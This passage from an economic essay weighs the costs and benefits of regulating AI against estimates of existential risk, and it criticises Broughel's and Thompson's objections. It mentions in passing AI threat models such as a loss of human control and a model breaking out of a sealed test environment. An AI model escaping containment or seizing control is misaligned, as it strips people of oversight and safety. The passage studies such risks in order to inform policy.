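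This result changes if AI also reduces mortality. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks can then be worth taking, because extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra money. The two findings differ mainly in the assumed benefits of AI, and they show why delayed medical advances are a stronger objection to AI rules than lost growth.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much society should pay to avoid the risk from AI if nobody can stop its development. Even at the level of risk they attribute to Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is small, the answer is at least 10% of consumption every year. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. However, they compare risky AI with a world in which the payment makes a good outcome certain, which no law can do. A government that paid 10% of consumption for a rule with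 a 20% chance of removing a tenth of the risk would be paying far more than the rule was worth.

The value placed on a life can matter as much as the probability of a catastrophe. *The Black Hole Case*, a 2009 article about lawsuits to stop a particle accelerator that the plaintiffs feared would destroy the Earth, criticises the judge Richard Posner for valuing a life at $50,000 when he assessed such a disaster. Posner chose a low figure because the risk was so small, so his figure can't be used for risks of several percent. The article objects that a life is worth the same whatever its chance of ending, and uses $5 million instead. At $50,000 a life, the loss of every American would count as only $17 trillion, and the rule in the worked example would not be worth having even if a catastrophe were certain.

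### Current estimates of the risk

The answer in the worked example depends on whether the risk is above or below a threshold somewhere between 1% and 2%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the averages were above 10%. Growiec and Prettner represent LeCun's view with probabilities of 1%, which they place at the very bottom of the range among AI experts. Jones also uses 1%, as a cautious baseline for roughly the next decade.

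Most of these numbers appear high enough to justify the rule, but that depends on when the catastrophe would happen. If researchers put the risk at 5% over a century and spread it evenly, the risk in each decade is only about 0.5%, and a rule that protected people for ten years would be worth $0.44 trillion, far below its cost. If nearly all of the 5% falls in the next ten years, the rule would be worth $4.42 trillion. An existential catastrophe can also mean a permanent loss of human control that leaves people alive. That would be terrible, but preventing it might not be worth $13 million per person.

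The survey also predates the AI systems and incidents of 2026. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, he said that almost everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic saw a decent chance that their AI systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Merchant (2026) reports in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* that other researchers at both companies confirmed they were worried. Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, disagrees with them and writes that "AI will not exterminate the human race".

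A "decent chance" could mean 5% or 40%. If the backfire share is 2%, the rule in the example is not worth having at a 5% risk but is easily worth having at 40%. Employees of AI companies know more about unreleased systems than outsiders do, but people who fear AI may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety. The employees' worry is a good reason to reject an estimate of one in a million, but a much weaker reason to choose 10% over 2%.

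### Pascal's mugging

Broughel objects mainly that this kind of calculation can justify almost anything. He calls the danger Pascal's mugging, after a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal thinks this almost impossible, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth more than the wallet. Broughel fears that campaigners will similarly use the end of humanity "as a sledgehammer" to shut down debate about the cost of a rule.

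An arbitrarily small chance of catastrophe can justify a costly rule only if the possible loss has no limit. If a government counts only its present citizens' lives, the loss is at most $4,420 trillion. If the chance of a catastrophe were one in a million, even a rule certain to prevent it would be worth only $4.4 billion, and the rule in the worked example would be worth $88 million, a tiny fraction of its cost. Counting everyone alive in the world at the same value would multiply the loss by about 24 and lower the break-even risk to around 0.07%, which is still about 700 times one in a million.

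Counting people who have not yet been born can make the possible loss so large that even a tiny risk justifies a rule, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. *The Black Hole Case* suggests adding $129,000 for each year of each person's life for as long as the Earth has left, which comes to $774 trillion a year for 6 billion people. The total loss grows with the length of that future, which nobody knows. If a catastrophe would prevent a trillion future lives worth $13 million each, the rule in the example would be worth having even if the risk were only about 1 in 170,000.

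Longtermists, who give great weight to the welfare of future generations, have argued that humanity should do much more to prevent catastrophes. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) agree with the conclusion but think one of the main longtermist arguments "overshoots", since it would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. A democratic government can't base its policy on such an argument. They argue that governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's basic sum supports their view, as it gives no weight to future generations.

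A 2% risk is far larger than the tiny chances in Pascal's mugging. At that level of risk, the rule in the example would cut each person's chance of dying by 1 in 2,500 over ten years. A seat-belt law that prevented 5% of deaths among people in vehicles in the 1990s cut it by only about 1 in 15,000 over ten years, and nobody considers seat-belt laws a case of Pascal's mugging. A seat-belt law saves some lives every year, while the AI rule would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and would otherwise make no difference to whether one happened. A government that cares about expected deaths should treat the two alike, though it will find the AI rule much harder to defend to voters who never see the benefit.

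The charge of mugging is therefore unpersuasive if the risk is at least as large as those covered by ordinary safety rules, the estimate is based on something other than the size of the disaster, and the rule is worth having even if only people alive today count. For the rule in the example, a risk of a few percent based on evidence about AI systems would meet these conditions.

Part of Broughel's worry still holds, but it applies more to the rule's effect than to the catastrophe. The example assumes that the rule removes 2% of the risk on average, and for a law that nobody has tried, it is hard to tell 2% from zero or from minus 2%. Multiplying a number that small and uncertain by $4,420 trillion can produce a large estimated benefit that is only a guess. Even campaigners who are confident that the risk is high can make this mistake if they have little idea whether their rule would reduce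 it.

### Broughel's own test

Broughel would avoid the trap by relying less on cost-benefit calculations. He wants supporters of a rule to show empirically that the problem exists and to prove that their solution would work. Asking them to show that the solution would work is reasonable, though "prove" is a high standard for any new law. Empirical evidence of the problem is impossible to provide for extinction, since nobody would be left to collect it. It makes more sense to ask for evidence of capabilities that could lead to extinction, such as a model's ability to break out of a sealed test environment or help someone grow a dangerous virus.

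He accepts strict rules in some cases. If software were likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce, he writes, legal restrictions on access to it would be reasonable. More generally, he thinks precaution is sensible for harms that are devastating, irreversible and "fairly likely", though he never says what probability counts as fairly likely. In the worked example, a 2% chance is enough to justify regulation. Few people would call that fairly likely, so his standard may require a much higher probability than the cost-benefit test he is replacing.

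Broughel also compares a strategy of prevention, which relies on regulation, with one of resilience, which relies on markets to make society richer and better able to cope with whatever happens. He lists eight combinations of how serious the risk from human-level AI is and how feasible a solution would be. Resilience is the better strategy in four, and either might be better in the other four, so he concludes that resilience should be the default.

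Counting the combinations this way treats them as equally likely and equally important. Resilience wins in four of them, including one where human-level AI is impossible and one where it is harmless. If those two together have a 10% chance, they should have little influence on policy. Resilience also can't help a society recover from extinction, however rich it is. Wealth can help beforehand, by paying for vaccines or better computer security, but that is prevention.

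Broughel's best point is that prevention might increase the danger, for example if a pause held back careful companies but not hostile states or terrorists. He concludes that regulators must weigh the risks of the two strategies against each other, which is the comparison that the bracket in the formula represents. But he calls the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "unclear" and gives no number for it or for the chance that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely.

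### Rolling the dice

Some people would reject a rule even if it were likely to save lives. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, responded to Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development with "Pacing the Frontier, AI's Digital Limits, AI Commissars" (14 September 2026). The post's summary calls the proposal unrealistic and mostly geared to political control of AI. In the closing passage, quoted by the software developer Manton Reece (2026), Thompson disliked the idea of a national or global regime to regulate intelligence so much that he preferred to "roll the dice" and trust people to cope. He added that surviving isn't everything and that living freely also counts for a lot. Reece was not sure he agreed with all of the passage's implications.

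This is a respectable position, and it can go into the formula as part of *C*. Many people have risked their lives for freedom, but the size of the risk matters. Suppose a global regime would cut a 10% chance of extinction to 5%. Anyone who rejects it for the sake of freedom accepts an extra one-in-twenty chance of death for themselves and for billions of people who may disagree. The loss of freedom also depends on the rule. A duty to test the largest models would restrict freedom far less than a world authority would. Thompson is writing about both national and global rules, and does not say how likely the dice are to come up badly.

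A week later, Thompson (2026) wrote in *Frontier Overhangs* that he rejected the premise of the doomsday argument because he doubted people's ability to foresee the future and had faith that humanity would work things out along the way. If that led to the most fantastical disaster, he wrote, he would stand by New Hampshire's motto, "Live Free or Die". Taken literally, the motto means that no probability of catastrophe would change his mind. Someone who believes this has no reason to weigh regulatory failure against a catastrophe, though they are not making a mistake about risk.

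Thompson also complains that people who fear AI give everyone who might ever exist the same moral weight as people alive today, which makes any innovation look too dangerous. That is a fair criticism of some longtermists, but Shulman and Thornley's case for cost-benefit analysis, Jones's baseline and the worked example can all support costly precautions without counting future people.

### Who weighs both sides

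The economists and writers who expect AI rules to fail have seldom weighed that expectation against the size of the risk. Cochrane, Cowen, Maxwell Tabarrok, Furman and Broughel all give reasons to expect rules to be costly, useless or counterproductive, but none multiplies a chance of failure by the harm a successful rule would prevent. Matthew Barnett and Richard Ngo were among those who came closest, in comments on someone else's essay.

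Economists who quantify a catastrophe have mostly left out regulatory failures. Jones allows for wasted money but not for backfire, and Growiec and Prettner assume that the payment works. Neither paper models regulatory capture. These economists therefore combine estimates of *p* with an optimistic bracket. Public choice writers have theories about the bracket but no estimate of *p*.

Filling in the missing numbers would show what people disagree about. With the other assumptions held fixed, a sceptic who accepts a 5% risk of catastrophe over the next ten years has to believe at least one of the following to reject the rule in the worked example: that its full cost is above $4.4 trillion, that its chance of working is below about 7%, or that a failure would add more than about 1.6% to the risk on average. A supporter who accepts a 1% risk has to find a rule that costs less than $0.88 trillion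 or removes more than 3.5% of the risk on average.
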